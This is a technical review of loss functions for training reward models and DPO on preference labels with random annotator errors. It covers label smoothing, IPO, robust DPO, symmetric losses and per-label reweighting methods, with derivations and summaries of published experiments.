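Developers can also keep the Bradley–Terry prediction and put the assumed flip rate into the training target or the loss. Label smoothing replaces the 100 percent target with a lower one, which keeps margins finite but compresses large margins even more than the flips do. A corrected loss called robust DPO undoes the compression on average, but when a pair has only one label, it pushes the margin up faster than ordinary training.

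### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains the model to give the recorded winner a probability of 1 − ε instead of 100 percent. Eric Mitchell proposed it for DPO in a 2023 note on noisy preferences, under the name conservative DPO. The loss puts a weight of 1 − ε on the recorded label and ε on its reverse:

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The log loss on the reversed label is always m higher than on the recorded one, because log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m. If L(m) is the ordinary log loss, the smoothed loss is therefore

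L(m) + εm

Smoothing adds a charge of ε for every point of margin in favour of the recorded winner. The slope is zero where 1 − σ(m) = ε, so the best margin is

m = log((1 − ε)/ε)

The limit is 2.9 for an ε of 5 percent and 2.2 for 10 percent. The same formula gives the ceiling on recorded labels, but this limit holds even for a pair with a single label.

With a finite margin, the KL penalty again limits how far the language model moves from the reference model, though the limit can be loose. With ε at 10 percent and β at 1, the ideal language model multiplies the reference model's odds on the winner by 9. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

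Smoothing also reduces the damage from memorised errors. With ε at 5 percent, a model that memorises a flipped label on an obvious pair gives the wrong answer a probability of 95 percent instead of nearly 100 percent. In the earlier example with 1,000 obvious pairs, this halves the expected loss on a second set of labels, from 0.66 to 0.33.

### Why smoothing does not undo the flips

Chowdhury and colleagues connect smoothing to the exact likelihood of a noisy label, whose loss is

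−log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]

The logarithm is concave, so the log of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logs (Jensen's inequality). The smoothed loss is therefore never below the exact loss. With ε at 5 percent, both losses are 0.69 at a margin of 0. At a margin of 6, the smoothed loss is 0.30 and the exact loss is 0.05. At a margin of −6, the smoothed loss is 5.7 and the exact loss is 3.0.

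Minimising an upper bound works well if the bound stays close to the exact loss. Here the gap keeps growing with the size of the margin, which moves the minimum. For a single label, the exact loss is lowest at an infinite margin, while the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of 2.9.

The two losses also disagree when labels are plentiful. Suppose everyone prefers the first answer, but slips reverse 5 percent of the labels. The recorded preference is then 95 percent, and the smoothed loss is lowest at

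σ(m) = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

Label smoothing adds more noise to labels that are already noisy. With smoothing, the fitted margin is 2.3, compared with 2.9 for the plain log loss. So it makes more sense to think of smoothing as a limit on confidence, like a weight penalty, than as a correction for flips.

### A fixed target for the margin

IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed as an alternative to DPO, also has a finite target but does not assume a flip rate. They show that DPO in effect maximises the log-odds that an answer wins, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds are infinite for an answer that always wins. IPO replaces them with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1.

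Suppose answer A always beats answer B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50 percent. Against an answer drawn at random from the two, A wins 75 percent of the time (counting a comparison with itself as half a win) and B wins 25 percent. The ideal model's log-odds on A are the difference, 1/2, divided by β. A's probability is then 62 percent when β is 1 and 99.3 percent when β is 0.1. Under DPO it is 100 percent for every β.

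In training, IPO minimises a squared loss:

(u − 1/(2β))²

Here u is the change in the language model's log-odds relative to the reference model. Since m = βu, the target margin is 1/2 for any β. Label smoothing has the same target only when ε is about 38 percent. When β is 0.1, IPO multiplies the reference odds on the winner by about 150.

Flips also do less harm to IPO's margins, because they shrink all of them by the same proportion, whereas they compress Bradley–Terry scores unevenly. If a share q of the labels favours the first answer, the best margin is (2q − 1)/2, and a flip rate of ε multiplies that margin by 1 − 2ε. A flip rate of 5 percent therefore shrinks every margin by 10 percent, which developers could offset by lowering β by 10 percent.

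The drawback is that every pair with a single label has the same target, whether the choice is obvious or close. A label that the model strongly contradicts also pulls harder than under the log loss. At a margin of −6, its pull is 13 times as strong as at 0, compared with twice as strong under the log loss. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible outputs, where it stayed closer to the reference model as β increased.

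### A loss that is right on average

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that could be computed on noisy labels and would equal, when averaged over the random flips, the ordinary loss on the clean labels. They adapted an idea from Natarajan and colleagues' (2013) work on classification with noisy labels.

Let f(m) be the loss we are looking for, and let m be the margin in favour of the answer that the annotator really preferred. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, giving a loss of f(m), and reversed with probability ε, giving f(−m). We need

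(1 − ε)f(m) + εf(−m) = L(m)

The same must hold for −m:

(1 − ε)f(−m) + εf(m) = L(−m)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

f(m) = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)]/(1 − 2ε)

To check that this loss is unbiased, we put it back into the average:

(1 − ε)f(m) + εf(−m)

= [(1 − ε)²L(m) − ε(1 − ε)L(−m) + ε(1 − ε)L(−m) − ε²L(m)]/(1 − 2ε)

= [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L(m)/(1 − 2ε) = L(m)

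The last step holds because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Chowdhury and colleagues call the method robust DPO, and the same loss works for reward models.

For the log loss, L(−m) = L(m) + m, so the formula simplifies to

f(m) = L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing adds a penalty that grows with the margin, whereas robust DPO subtracts one. With an assumed flip rate ε of 5 percent and a margin of 6, robust DPO gives a correct label a loss of −0.33 and a flipped label a loss of 6.34. Weighted by 95 and 5 percent, these losses average 0.0025, the ordinary DPO loss on a correct label at that margin.

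### The cost of flipped labels in theory

Chowdhury and colleagues also proved a limit on the error in the fitted parameters. Leaving out constants, it is

√(d/n) / (γβ(1 − 2ε))

where d is the number of parameters, n is the number of comparisons and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins that the model can reach. Flips multiply the limit by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the same guarantee requires 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons. That is 23 percent more for a flip rate of 5 percent, 56 percent more for 10 percent and 25 times as many for 40 percent.

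The proof assumes that developers know ε and that every label has the same chance of being reversed. It also assumes bounded parameters and scores, which rules out infinite margins. The guarantee still weakens quickly as the allowed margins grow. The slope of the logistic function falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.0025 at 6, so allowing margins of up to 6 makes the guarantee about 100 times looser.

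The error shrinks to zero with more data only if the model's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features and the data covers all of those features. The first condition holds when developers train just the final layer. For a full neural network, the limit on the error includes a term that more data does not remove.

### Four losses compared

The table compares the losses at a flip rate of 5 percent. The random-response likelihood is the one Christiano and colleagues used, with λ at 10 percent. The last column shows results for the earlier example with true margins of 3 and 6 and unlimited labels, where each comparison is fitted separately.

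| Loss | Gradient weight at m = 6 | Gradient weight at m = −6 | Best margin for a single label | Fitted margins (true values 3 and 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log loss | 0.002 | 0.998 | infinite | 2.28 and 2.90 |
| Random-response likelihood | 0.002 | 0.04 | infinite | 3 and 6 |
| Label smoothing | −0.048 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.87 and 2.23 |
| Robust DPO | 0.058 | 1.05 | infinite | 3 and 6 |

Smoothing subtracts ε from the ordinary gradient weight. At a margin of 6, this weight is negative, so even a correct label pulls the margin down. A flipped label keeps about 95 percent of its usual pull. Smoothing therefore limits the margins but does little to protect the model from wrong labels.

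Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.056, to every weight, so a flipped label pulls even harder than usual. It can still recover the true margin because correct labels get the same addition and there are many more of them. On a pair with a true margin of 6, 94.8 percent of the recorded labels favour the better answer. When the model's margin is also 6, each of these labels pulls it up with a weight of 0.058 and each of the other 5.2 percent pulls it down with a weight of 1.05, so the two sides balance exactly.

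If a pair has only one label, or all its labels agree, no contrary labels balance the extra push. The gradient weight never falls below 0.056, so the margin keeps rising at a nearly constant rate. In the earlier one-pair calculation, robust DPO reaches 99.9 percent after a training time of 74, compared with 1,005 for the plain log loss. Its loss also has no lower limit, because the discount keeps growing with the margin. The same happens for a pair with many labels if more than 95 percent of them agree.

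Robust DPO therefore corrects the bias from flips but worsens the extreme probabilities caused by too few labels. It depends more on early stopping or a weight penalty, and the penalty must be stronger. In the one-pair example with a penalty of c = 0.01, the best margin rises from 3.4 under the plain log loss to 5.8, a probability of 99.7 percent.

The runaway margins come from combining the correction with the log loss. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the same formula works with other losses, including IPO's. With IPO's loss, the target margin stays finite, rising only from 0.5 to 0.56 at a flip rate of 5 percent.

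### Early tests of robust DPO

The first test used film reviews from IMDb. A small language model, GPT-2 Large, received the first 20 tokens (short pieces of text) of a review and had to continue it in a positive tone. For each opening, Chowdhury and colleagues generated four reviews, scored their sentiment with another model, and compared them in pairs, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They trained on 10,000 pairs after reversing 40 percent of the labels at random.

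| Training | Final reward, DPO version | Final reward, reward-model version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Plain loss, flipped labels | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, flipped labels | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased loss, flipped labels | 0.99 | 0.94 |

IPO, tested only in the DPO version, reached 0.82. Under plain DPO, the reward was 0.93 after 200 training steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 at the end.

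This test suited the unbiased loss. Before the flips, the review with the higher score always won, so the true preference was 100 percent on every pair and the correct margin was infinite. A loss that keeps pushing margins up cannot overshoot that target. Smoothing was at a disadvantage because flipping 40 percent of the labels had already lowered the recorded preference to 60 percent, and smoothing with the same ε lowers the fitted preference to 52 percent, which leaves almost nothing to learn from. The test shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but it used a flip rate far above the 11 percent or less that agreement between human annotators suggests.

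The second test used Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about dialogue, without added flips. The true flip rate was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 10 to 40 percent with robust DPO. The best was 10 percent, the lowest they tried, and they used it for smoothing too. They then measured how much each method improved the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, compared with the model before preference training. For GPT-2 Large, the improvement was 22 percent with DPO, 18 percent with smoothing and 24 percent with robust DPO. For the larger Llama-2-7B, it was 46, 39 and 51 percent, respectively.

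Robust DPO did better both times, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to smoothing, whose ε was chosen for another method. The best ε also doesn't measure how often annotators made mistakes, because a higher ε makes training increase margins faster, which may help or hurt for reasons unrelated to flips.

### Labels between 0 and 100 percent

Language models used as annotators can give a probability instead of a plain choice. Training towards a probability q leads to a finite margin, log(q/(1 − q)), unless q is exactly 0 or 1. Whether that margin is sensible depends on where q comes from.

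In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a report from Anthropic, a language model judged which of two answers better followed a written principle. When the developers had the model reason step by step first, its reasoning typically included an explicit choice, so the resulting probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent. They were also poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the judgements were right. The developers limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which led to "better and more robust behavior".

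A label of 60 percent corresponds to a margin of only 0.4. For a judgement near 100 percent, limiting labels to between 40 and 60 percent has the same effect as smoothing with an ε of 40 percent, but that does not mean that 40 percent of the judgements were wrong. Unlike smoothing, the limit leaves probabilities already in that range unchanged. It also gives nearly all confident judgements the same target, so the reward model has to use shared features to learn which differences are large.

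Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, argue that the amount of smoothing should vary between pairs. They ask which ε brings the gradient from one randomly drawn label closest to the average gradient over many labels. With no smoothing, the gradient is right on average but varies a lot. With an ε of 50 percent, it does not vary at all but contains no information about the label. If p is the true preference, the squared error is smallest at

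ε = 2p(1 − p)

This is 50 percent for an even split, 32 percent for a preference of 80 percent and zero for a preference of 100 percent. The resulting predictions are cautious, so a true preference of 80 percent is fitted as 61 percent. The rule therefore smooths close choices most and obvious ones least. Accounting for slips requires nearly the opposite, because slips distort the margins most on obvious pairs.

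Since the flip rate p is unknown, Huang and colleagues group pairs by how confident the model is and estimate p as the share of labels in each group that contradict the model. For a true preference of 80 percent, that share is ideally 20 percent, which gives a fitted preference of 68 percent. This works as long as the model has not memorised its labels. Once it has, the training labels no longer contradict it, so most of the smoothing disappears.

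### Labels that change during training

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) softens the labels with the model's own predictions. After each pass over the data, it replaces every label with a mixture:

new label = (1 − b) × old label + b × predicted probability

The paper illustrates the problem with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first option with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the third option has a 27 percent chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, ordinary training ranks it infinitely far above the best option.

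With the right settings, the scores of frequently compared options change faster than their labels and reach roughly the right values. When a comparison is rare, its label drifts towards 50 percent before the score has moved far, so the margin stays near zero.

This works only for a limited time. In a simplified version of the method, the only stable point is a margin of zero and a label of 50 percent for every pair, so enough training would erase everything the model had learned. The method therefore needs a stopping rule, as ordinary training does.

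The experiments used reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Test loss began to rise after one or two passes with ordinary training but kept falling with the new method. The experiments used a b of 0.7, which changes the labels a lot. If the model gives a recorded winner a 30 percent chance, the label drops from 100 to 51 percent after one pass. After each pass, returning to the version of the model with the lowest validation loss also helped.

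A larger reward model generated the labels in this test using the Bradley–Terry rule. The results are therefore evidence that changing labels can limit how much a model memorises ordinary randomness, but the test included no errors at a constant rate. In real data, softening labels with the model's predictions could also erase correct labels that the model has not yet learned to predict.

### Planning for the worst label

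Another group of methods assumes that the label probability might be wrong by some amount and trains against the worst case. DPO-PRO, which Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, starts from a probability q, such as a share of votes. It considers every probability within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q, where the developer chooses ρ, and uses the one that gives the current model the highest loss. Unless that range runs past 0 or 100 percent, the loss becomes

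log loss with target q + √(ρq(1 − q)) · |m|

The second term again penalizes the margin, as in label smoothing, but the penalty is largest when votes are evenly split. With ρ at 0.1, a vote share of 80 percent gives a fitted preference of 67 percent. For any share between about 35 and 65 percent, the best margin is exactly zero, so the model treats the pair as a tie.

When each pair has one plain label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty disappears and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO. It therefore does nothing about extreme probabilities on such data unless developers smooth the labels first, as Kim and colleagues suggest. *TPO* (2026) avoids this by letting a recorded label be wrong with a probability of up to ρ. The penalty is then ρm for positive margins and zero for negative ones. The best margin for a single label is the same as with smoothing at ε = ρ, but when the model contradicts a label,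 the gradient is as strong as in ordinary DPO.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, using a reward model's probabilities as the true preferences. They mixed in reversed preferences at rates of 30 and 60 percent. With GPT-4o mini as judge, plain DPO won slightly more often than DPO-PRO at 0 and 30 percent noise, and DPO-PRO won more often at 60 percent. At that rate the training data favours the worse answer on average, so a method that learns less from the data has an advantage.

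A second test looks better for DPO-PRO but is harder to interpret. Language models wrote scoring rules for deciding which participants in a maternal health programme should get phone calls. With 30 percent noise, DPO-PRO's win rate was 64 percent and DPO's was 45 percent. Without noise, DPO-PRO's was 35 percent and DPO's was 55 percent. Noisier labels should not nearly double a method's win rate, which suggests that results in this test vary a lot between runs.

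### The unbiased losses of 2026

In July 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, presented two new losses, one for reward models (URM) and one for DPO (UDPO). Both have the form

−log[(e^m + a)/(e^m + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε)

The fraction inside the logarithm equals σ(m) + aσ(−m), and multiplying it by 1 − ε gives

(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)

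This is the exact probability of a noisy label. The new loss therefore differs from the random-response likelihood of 2017 only by a constant, log(1 − ε), which does not affect training. "Unbiased" here means that the average loss has its minimum at the true margin if ε is correct, not that it equals the loss on clean labels, which is what the word means in robust DPO.

Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate is safe with their loss, assuming that annotators would always prefer the same answer if they made no errors. The result fails when annotators sincerely disagree, because too high a flip rate makes minority preferences look like errors, as in the earlier example of long and short answers. Choosing a high flip rate to be safe can therefore create the extreme probabilities developers want to avoid.

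The experiments are still useful because they compare the old likelihood directly with the alternatives, which the original work on that likelihood did not do. Wang and colleagues trained two small language models on a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, with 0, 20 or 40 percent of the labels flipped in addition to any existing errors. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 20 answers, and GPT-5 compared the chosen answers with answers from the model before preference training. The table gives the average win rate over both datasets and all three flip rates.

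| Loss | Reward model, Llama-3.2-3B | Reward model, Qwen-3-1.7B | DPO-style training, Llama-3.2-3B | DPO-style training, Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log loss | 75.5% | 63.9% | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| Label smoothing | 75.7% | 65.0% | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| IPO | not tested | not tested | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| Unbiased correction (robust DPO) | 75.7% | 65.9% | 84.7% | 74.5% |
| Exact noisy likelihood (URM and UDPO) | 79.4% | 70.1% | 85.9% | 79.4% |

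The exact likelihood has the highest average in every column. Label smoothing made little difference to the reward models and slightly hurt DPO. The exact likelihood gets part of its advantage from the heavy artificial noise. Without added flips, it improved the Llama reward model's win rate by 1.4 points on dialogue and 3.4 points on summaries.

The large gains over DPO are harder to attribute to how the methods handle label errors. On summaries without added flips, the Llama model had a win rate of 72 percent with DPO, but 86 or 87 percent with IPO, robust DPO and UDPO. IPO holds margins near a small target, while robust DPO pushes them up without limit. Since such different methods improved on DPO by about the same amount, training settings or some weakness of DPO unrelated to flipped labels may explain much of the gain.

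## Can training discount or correct individual wrong labels?

Label smoothing and robust DPO apply the same correction to every label. Other methods discount or reverse individual labels to which the model assigns a very low probability, because once a model has learned the general pattern, those labels are more likely to be mistakes. This can work for random flips on clear pairs, but on close pairs nobody can tell a flip from a sincere choice. Some of these methods also create extreme probabilities.

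### Losses that cancel out random flips

Let ℓ(m) be the loss on a recorded label and ℓ(−m) the loss on its reverse. A loss is symmetric if the two always add up to the same constant:

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = C

With a flip rate of ε, the average loss is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(C − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εC

The flips only rescale the clean loss and add a constant. As long as ε is below one half, the same model minimises both the clean and the noisy loss, and developers don't need to know ε.

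A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and for the opposite label add up to a constant. The log loss is not symmetric, since this sum is 1.4 at a margin of 0 and 6.0 at a margin of 6. The sigmoid loss, σ(−m), is symmetric because σ(−m) + σ(m) = 1. Its gradient weight is σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.0025 at −6, so a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction has almost no effect on the gradient.

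The drawback is that the model no longer learns how strong a preference is. If a share q of the labels favours the first answer, the average sigmoid loss is

q − (2q − 1)σ(m)

For any q above one half, this is lowest at an infinite margin. Liang and colleagues prove the same for noisy labels, where the best prediction is 100 percent whenever the true preference is above 50 percent. Even with unlimited labels, the best prediction for a 51 percent preference is therefore 100 percent. The symmetry condition preserves the order of the answers but makes the problem of extreme probabilities worse.

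### When the log loss gets the order wrong

The log loss is convex, so linear models trained with it have no poor local minima. No useful loss is both convex and symmetric, because the only convex functions that meet the symmetry condition are straight lines, which have no minimum unless they are flat.

In 2010 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted sum of simple ones, can fail under random label noise when it uses a convex loss. For any loss in a broad convex class that includes the log loss, and any flip rate between zero and one half, they constructed a dataset that boosting learns easily from clean labels. Once labels are flipped at random at that rate, boosting does no better than chance. Stopping early or limiting the total size of the weights does not prevent this.

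The same thing happens in a small preference example. A reward model scores answers on two features, and annotators would always prefer the better answer if they made no mistakes. The table shows how much the better answer exceeds the worse one on each feature, and the margins that minimise the log loss when 10 percent of labels are flipped.

| Kind of pair | Share of pairs | First feature | Second feature | Fitted margin |
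|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1 | 0 | 2.45 |
| B | 25% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| C | 50% | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

Scoring on the first feature alone would order every pair correctly. With clean labels, training can raise the first feature's weight without limit and gets every pair right. But flipped labels on the A pairs stop that weight at about 2.5, where the first feature adds only 0.05 to the other pairs' margins. Training then relies on the second feature to fit the B pairs, which puts all the C pairs in the wrong order, and more labels would not change this.

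Long and Servedio showed that such datasets exist, but they did not show that preference data resembles them. Their theorem is also about models that combine fixed, simple classifiers. A network flexible enough to give each kind of pair its own margin would give all three kinds a margin of 2.2 and order the pairs correctly.

### Three methods with similar losses

Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, combines the sigmoid loss with the DPO loss and gives the sigmoid loss 14 times the weight. They keep some of the DPO loss because it leads to softer preferences, which they suggest might avoid discrimination against minorities.

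ROPO also filters the data, alternating between training the model and dropping the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped pair, the model writes new answers to the prompt, and the algorithm adds a comparison in which one of the original answers beats a new one. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a simpler filter, which chooses a reward model and a 1 − ε share of the labels together so that the model fits those labels as well as possible.

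In a test on summaries with some labels artificially flipped, 60 percent of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had flipped labels, compared with 34 percent for DPO. This difference must come from how the models were trained, because both losses fall as the margin rises, so the same pairs would have the highest loss under either one if the model were the same.

Still, 40 percent of the labels in ROPO's top fifth were correct. Dropping a fixed 20 percent of labels does more harm when errors are rarer. If the true flip rate is 5 percent, at least three quarters of the dropped labels are correct, even with perfect detection. Liang and colleagues recommend 20 percent because they assume that 20 to 30 percent of labels are usually noisy, but the figures behind that range mostly measure disagreement rather than error.

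Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), weights each label in proportion to P^(1/β′), where P is the probability the model gives the recorded label and β′ is a setting. In the paper's example, two labels have log-likelihoods of −0.1 and −1. Their weights are about 2 and 0 when β′ is 0.1, and about 1.4 and 0.6 when β′ is 1, the default.

The paper presents this as protection against a worst-case distribution of the data. But its formula searches for the reweighted dataset with the highest likelihood, so it favours labels that the model already predicts well. With β′ at 1, the loss over a whole dataset is

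−log(average of P)

This is lowest exactly where the average sigmoid loss is lowest, so it also produces the jump from 51 to 100 percent. The match is only approximate when training computes the average over small batches.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, a method designed to be what statisticians call redescending, meaning that a label's influence falls to zero as the model contradicts it more strongly. It does this by multiplying a label's pull by roughly P^γ. The paper classifies DPO, IPO, label smoothing, robust DPO and Dr. DPO as lacking this property, but this is doubtful for Dr. DPO, because its weight also goes to zero with P. The random-response likelihood from 2017, which the paper does not discuss, also has the property.

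With the default γ of 2, Hölder-DPO's training loss is −3P² + 2P³. Adding the loss for the reversed label, which replaces P with 1 − P, gives −1 at every margin. So this loss is symmetric too, and minimizing it also pushes the predicted probability of the majority label toward 1, however small the majority.

| Loss | Gradient weight at m = 0 | Gradient weight at m = −6 | Fitted preference if 60% of labels favour the first answer |
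|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.998 | 60% |
| Random-response likelihood, λ = 10% | 0.45 | 0.04 | 61% |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.25 | 0.002 | 100% |
| ROPO's loss | 1.00 | 0.26 | 88% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.38 | 0.00004 | 100% |

These losses suit developers who only need the better answer to score higher. They are a poor choice if the size of the margin matters, as it does when a KL penalty has to balance the score.

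Hölder-DPO also estimates the share of wrong labels. The estimate assumes that the correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability. This is reasonable for obvious pairs, but when the true preference is 60 percent, a flipped label typically has a probability of 40 percent.

The estimate also depends on γ. In a test on film reviews with 40 percent of labels flipped, it ranged from 24 to 44 percent as Fujisawa and colleagues varied γ from 1 to 8. For Anthropic's dialogue dataset, where nobody knows the true rate, the method estimated 25 percent. In many of the pairs it flagged, both answers gave information that a chatbot should have refused to provide. Choosing between two bad answers is close to arbitrary, so the 25 percent probably doesn't measure how often annotators mislabeled a pair by accident.

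### Estimating whether a label is wrong

Other methods estimate the probability that each label is wrong. Suppose annotators flip 10 percent of labels, and the model gives a recorded label a probability of 2 percent. There are two ways the label could have come about:

- The annotator preferred the recorded winner and recorded it correctly, which has probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018.
- The annotator preferred the other answer and slipped, which has probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098.

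By Bayes' rule, the chance of a flip is 0.098/(0.098 + 0.018), or about 84 percent.

Training can then use a target of about 16 percent for this label instead of 100 percent. The label's pull is the target minus the model's prediction, so it falls from 0.98 to about 0.14. The random-response likelihood with λ at 20 percent gives exactly the same pull, so repeating this calculation before every training step is, on its own, equivalent to training with that likelihood. However, this approach also allows the flip rate to vary from person to person.

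Crowd-BT, a 2013 method for ranking items from crowdsourced comparisons, estimates a separate reliability for each annotator. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Like Bootkrajang and Kabán's procedure, its method alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and refitting the model. But it estimates each annotator's reliability separately, by averaging these probabilities over that annotator's labels.

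The chance that a label is wrong can depend heavily on the annotator's reliability. If the model assigns a label a probability of 2 percent, the chance that the label was flipped is 50 percent for an annotator who is 98 percent reliable, but 95 percent for one who is 70 percent reliable. Without annotator identifiers, the method can learn only a single error rate for all annotators.

Cao and colleagues prove that repeating these updates recovers each annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. This condition is hard to meet because the probabilities are usually too extreme. If the model has memorised its labels, every label looks correct, so every annotator looks reliable.

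While an annotator's estimated reliability is above 50 percent, training still moves the model's prediction toward the recorded label, though only weakly when the probability is low. This is because Bayes' rule then always gives a target above the model's current prediction. Their further claim that a low probability reverses the direction of training is therefore wrong in this case.

RE-PO also works with losses that do not come from a probability model. It uses the loss on the reversed label minus the loss on the recorded label as a margin. For IPO, this margin is 2u/β, where u is the change in the language model's log-odds. With β at 0.1, a change of 0.5 gives a margin of 10, and RE-PO would treat a label that contradicts a margin this large as almost certainly wrong. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that for such losses the new objective can differ from the original one.

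### Letting the flip rate vary between pairs

An annotator may be reliable on short answers and careless on long ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces FA-DPO, which uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that each pair's label was flipped. The inputs are the lengths of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the model's scores. The method then uses this estimate in the exact likelihood of a noisy label. If the estimate exceeds 50 percent, training pushes the margin in the direction opposite to the label.

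The features FA-DPO uses do not depend on which answer won, so the method can learn that labels are less reliable when the answers differ a lot in length, but not that annotators wrongly favour the longer one.

The method guarantees that the preference model is correct in the limit if the flip probabilities are correct, and that the flip model converges quickly if the preference model is already accurate. In practice, developers have to learn both from the same labels, and they can rarely use those labels to distinguish flips from moderate preferences. Xu and colleagues fit the flip model first, using what the language model has learned early in training, and then update the two in turn. They rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise mistakes.

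Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. Their method, R³M, lets training add a correction δ to the margin of any label, at a price of κ per point. Minimising the loss

−log σ(m + δ) + κ|δ|

leaves δ at zero as long as the label's gradient weight is below κ. For a more strongly contradicted label, δ grows until the weight is exactly κ. With κ at 0.3, no label can pull harder than 0.3, but a contradicted label never loses its pull completely.

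Bukharin and colleagues prove that R³M finds the true rewards and the outliers if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. For example, a dataset of 10,000 labels might contain 100 wrong ones and a dataset of a million might contain 1,000, so the error rate falls from 1 to 0.1 percent. The condition fails if annotators make mistakes at a constant rate, because the number of wrong labels then grows as fast as the dataset.

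Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, address the case of a constant share. Their method, RW-DPO, gives every label its own weight w between 0 and 1. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label before any slip, then

P(recorded label) = wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

With a weight of 1, training uses the label as given; with 0.5, it ignores the label; and with 0, it reverses the label.

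If every label had a freely adjustable weight, training could discount any label the model failed to predict. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for lowering a weight. The penalty rises at first and then levels off, so reversing a label incurs a fixed penalty. Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the language model. A label keeps a weight of exactly 1 if the model's margin matches it or contradicts it only slightly. RW-DPO measures contradiction relative to the typical spread of margins, because margins grow during training and a fixed threshold would flag more and more labels.

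For models with linear scores, Luo and colleagues prove that the weights and the direction of the preferences approach the truth even if a constant share of labels is wrong. This requires true margins that grow faster than the logarithm of the number of labels, and a first fit that points in nearly the right direction. The proof does not cover the settings they used for language models, which kept every weight above one half, so training discounted suspicious labels but never reversed them.

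*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds ties as a third possibility, alongside correct and flipped labels. For each label, the method computes a weight for each possibility and uses the weights to mix three losses. The weight for a correct label applies to the ordinary DPO loss, the weight for a flipped label to the DPO loss on the reversed label, and the weight for a tie to a loss that pulls the margin towards zero.

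The shares depend on how a label's margin compares with the recent average. If the average margin is 2, a label with a margin of 1 leans towards "flipped", even though the model scores the label's preferred answer higher. The method also has trouble recognising ties. In a test, pairs of equally rated answers had an average tie share of 9.4 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for other pairs, and a flip share of 19.4 percent, compared with 12.7 percent. Cho and colleagues describe the shares as guides for training rather than judgments about whether individual labels are correct.

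### What a single label can reveal

Luo and colleagues also worked out how well anyone could detect a flip from one label. Suppose we know the true margin d between two answers, and a flip is as likely as no flip before we see the label. The best rule is to call the label flipped if it contradicts the sign of d. This is wrong whenever the annotator sincerely preferred the lower-scoring answer, which has a probability of

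1/(1 + e^|d|)

Real flips are rarer than that. The last column of the table uses Bayes' rule with a flip rate of 5 percent.

| True margin | Error with equal prior odds | Chance that a contrary label is a flip, at a 5% flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 27% | 13% |
| 3 | 5% | 51% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 96% |

At a flip rate of 5 percent, a contrary label is more likely to be a flip than a sincere choice only if the true margin is above 2.9, which is also the ceiling on the margin in recorded labels. Below that margin, reversing contrary labels would introduce more errors than it removed. No method can improve on this with one label per pair, because the data don't contain the information needed to tell flips from sincere choices.

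Flips distort the fitted margins most on obvious pairs, where they are also easiest to detect, which reduces the harm from this limit. But finding every flip in a large dataset is infeasible. With 20,000 labels, it would require a true margin of about 10 on every pair, which corresponds to a preference above 99.99 percent.

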